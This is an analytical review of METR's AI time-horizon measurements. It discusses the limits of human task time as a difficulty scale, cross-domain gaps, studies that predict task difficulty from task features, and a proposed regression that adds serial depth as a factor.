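METR has warned since May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has 228 tasks. Estimates below that limit were already imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for many of them are guesses. METR (2026) reported that by June it could not establish an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5, even with 38 of its hardest software tasks.

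*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is well above the old suite's 16-hour limit, so the work-week figure depends on the much longer tasks METR has added.

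METR also added open-ended tasks, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. A lack of judgment seems a more likely cause than task length.

Human time is also a weak predictor for some short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for models than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose almost in a straight line. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours,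 although both are tenfold increases.

### What human time contains

METR's Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" here means that one person works through the task in sequence, and the time this takes doesn't measure the task's serial depth. METR leaves out tasks that people could easily divide among themselves, so its long tasks must contain some steps that depend on earlier ones. But a two-hour task might have a chain of five such steps or fifty.

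Human time also includes things that are neither work nor depth in the sense used here. One task might take a person an hour because they have to read a long manual to find a single setting, and another because they have to run twenty tests, each depending on the result of the one before. Both tasks have the same length on METR's scale, but a model can read the manual in seconds.

How long a task takes a person also depends heavily on what they already know. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on real issues from METR's own code as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, and were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. This makes sense, because contractors and models both start without knowing the code. The contractors probably spent some of the extra time reading and some on rounds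 of trying things out, and those rounds would count as interaction depth.

People may also go through more rounds than a task requires. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people, partly because they look things up less and often write code in one go that a person would develop over several rounds. So a task can take people a long time because they work through a long chain of steps that an agent doesn't need.

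At least one other property of tasks, their "messiness", improves on predictions from human time. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 messiness factors, such as whether the situation is novel or the environment changes during the task. Among tasks that take humans equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. To improve on human time as well, depth would have to predict success among such tasks.

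### Where human time predicts poorly

Tasks that take humans the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for models, depending on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks in 2025. Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required using a computer through its visual interface.

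Depth probably doesn't explain this gap. The paper on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If a model often misses the button, its horizon will be short even when the sequence of clicks is simple. Inaccurate clicks may not explain the similar result on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying text. The OSWorld estimate is also rough, because METR had only overall scores and had to assume that β was 0.6.

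Differences in the other direction can be just as large. Epoch AI, a research group, points to a similar calculation for chess, in which programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, even though they could do almost nothing except play chess.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no significant correlation with the success of OpenAI's o1. Kwa expected price to be a decent substitute for an engineer's hours and writes that he still doesn't know why it wasn't. The result is limited evidence against human time as a predictor, because nobody timed people on the jobs and prices may not follow hours closely.

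The other substitute was the length of a video that a model answers questions about. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. Irrelevant footage doesn't seem to explain why the drop was small, because on another benchmark GPT-4o-mini's accuracy hardly depended on the total length of the segments needed for the answer. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more basic steps, because the questions are often about equally long for short and long videos. If so, the result supports the idea that the number of steps matters more than the amount of material. It can't show whether the steps have to depend on one another.

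### Why METR emphasises the trend

Kwa argues that the growth rate of horizons matters more than any particular model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate because errors in the horizons affect all models in a similar way. If a suite's tasks are unusually easy, every model's horizon will be too long, but the doubling time will change little. Even a tenfold error in all horizons would shift a forecast by only 3.3 doublings. That is 23 months at the paper's original rate of one doubling every seven months, and 12 months at the recent rate of one every 3.6 months.

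*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) argues that tasks are hard in too many different ways for human working time to be a common scale. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. A reader replied that the trend in time horizons is an empirical regularity and doesn't need a theory of difficulty behind it. METR's results give this reply some support, since horizons grew at least exponentially in every domain it examined.

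The reply is reasonable for forecasts of when models will manage month-long software projects on average, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two month-long projects to give an agent. The trend could also be misleading if the mix of tasks changes. If depth makes tasks harder, and the longest tasks in a new suite are shallower for their length than the older tasks, horizons would seem to grow faster than they would have on tasks like the old ones.

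### Predicting success from a task's features

Timing people is expensive, so some researchers try to predict success from what they can learn about a task without running an agent. Three large-scale studies from 2026 did this, but none included a measure of depth.

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) used results from four programming benchmarks to try to predict the difficulty of new tasks. They assumed that an agent of ability θ passes a task of difficulty b with probability σ(θ − b), and estimated θ and b from which agents passed which tasks. They then predicted difficulty from a numerical summary of each task's text and a language model's ratings of the task on 15 criteria, such as how complex the fix is and how easy it is to check.

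The table gives the AUC, the score Zhao used in *GRADE*. It is the chance that a random successful run is ranked above a random failed one. The middle column gives the score for the study's method. The last column uses difficulties estimated from the agents' actual results, so it shows roughly the best the method could do.

| Benchmark | Agent's average success only | With task features | With difficulty estimated from results |
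|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The features achieved between 30% and 54% of the possible improvement. The share was lowest on Terminal-Bench, where Huang and colleagues found that deeper tasks had lower pass rates. Depth might therefore account for some of the rest of the improvement.

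The most useful source of information varied by benchmark. Removing the reference solution from the ratings lowered the AUC on GSO from 0.774 to 0.728, while removing the state of the code repository mattered most on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, no single source made much difference. A rating of how complex a fix is probably reflects work, depth and required knowledge together, so it can't be used as a measure of depth alone.

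Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied many more tasks but only one agent. The model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted 45,769 repair tasks from 1,553 repositories, an average of 4.8 times each. They used 54 features of the correct change, the repository and the instructions to predict whether at least one attempt at a task would succeed, with an AUC of 0.863. The features explained 41% of the variation in pass rates.

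The three strongest features were the number of lines the correct change deletes, the number of separate blocks it edits, and the average distance between those blocks. The first two mainly measure the amount of work. Scattered edits could depend on one another or could be the same small correction in twenty places. The study's features with "depth" in their names count levels of nested folders or clauses.

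Features of the repository alone gave an AUC of 0.839. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising repositories, because the researchers split the data by task, so the same repository could appear in both the training and test data. A repository's exact size and number of files could then reveal how often the agent succeeds there, even if size itself doesn't make a task hard.

In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) covered the widest range of work, with 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 combinations of model and agent software. They showed that AUC can make a poor predictor look good when the data include many agents. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, because successful runs come more often from strong agents. This criticism doesn't apply to Al-Haque and Johnson, who tested only one agent.

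Krsteski and Meyer therefore compared the predicted ranking of tasks within each benchmark with the actual one. With all their features, the rank correlation was 0.399, but it was only 0.225 on benchmarks that the predictor had not seen. These correlations correspond to about 16% and 5% of the variation in ranks. The strongest group of features measured entropy. A language model first wrote out its reasoning about a task without attempting it, and a smaller model then read this text. Entropy measures how uncertain the smaller model was about each next token. The entropy features alone reached a correlation of 0.193, compared with 0.086 for the length of the task description. Entropy may be higher for unfamiliar tasks as well as for complicated ones, and it doesn't measure the number of dependent steps.

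Krsteski and Meyer also used estimated difficulty to predict human time for 1,676 tasks with human times, with a rank correlation of 0.42. This is much weaker than the relationship on METR's original tasks, though the two comparisons use different tasks and methods.

### A regression with depth in it

A direct test would measure depth, work and human time on the same tasks, in several domains, and fit a model such as

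log-odds of success = aⱼ + gₖ − b log t − c log W − d log D,

where aⱼ is the ability of agent j and gₖ is an adjustment for domain k. If d is positive, deeper tasks are harder than other tasks in the same domain with equal human time and equal work. Computational depth and interaction depth would need separate terms, because a script can take over a long calculation but often can't take over a series of observations.

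Fitting the model without human time as well would be useful. If dependent steps slow people down as much as they hinder agents, d could be close to zero with t in the model and clearly positive without it. Depth would then be a cause of failure, but forecasters with good data on human time could ignore it.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the formula. If the logarithms of depth and human time have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of d is 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. METR's rule against easily divided tasks probably makes this problem worse, because it removes tasks that are long but shallow. A better set would include pairs of tasks such as six unrelated ten-minute repairs and one hour-long repair with six dependent stages.

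By a standard approximation, a study needs about 80 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation as large as the −0.31 that Huang and colleagues found, and more than 300 to have the same chance of detecting one half that size. METR's 228 tasks fall between these numbers, but they belong to only 79 families of similar tasks, so they provide less information than 228 unrelated tasks would.

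No published study appears to have run this regression. Huang and colleagues included depth and work but not human time, and all their tasks were in a terminal. METR has human times for several domains but no measure of work or depth. Krsteski and Meyer's collection has agents' results from many domains and human times for 1,676 tasks, so the regression mainly needs depth estimates for a few hundred of them. Turn caps could supply these estimates for tasks that agents do by typing commands, as long as the models used to measure depth are not the ones whose success the regression predicts.
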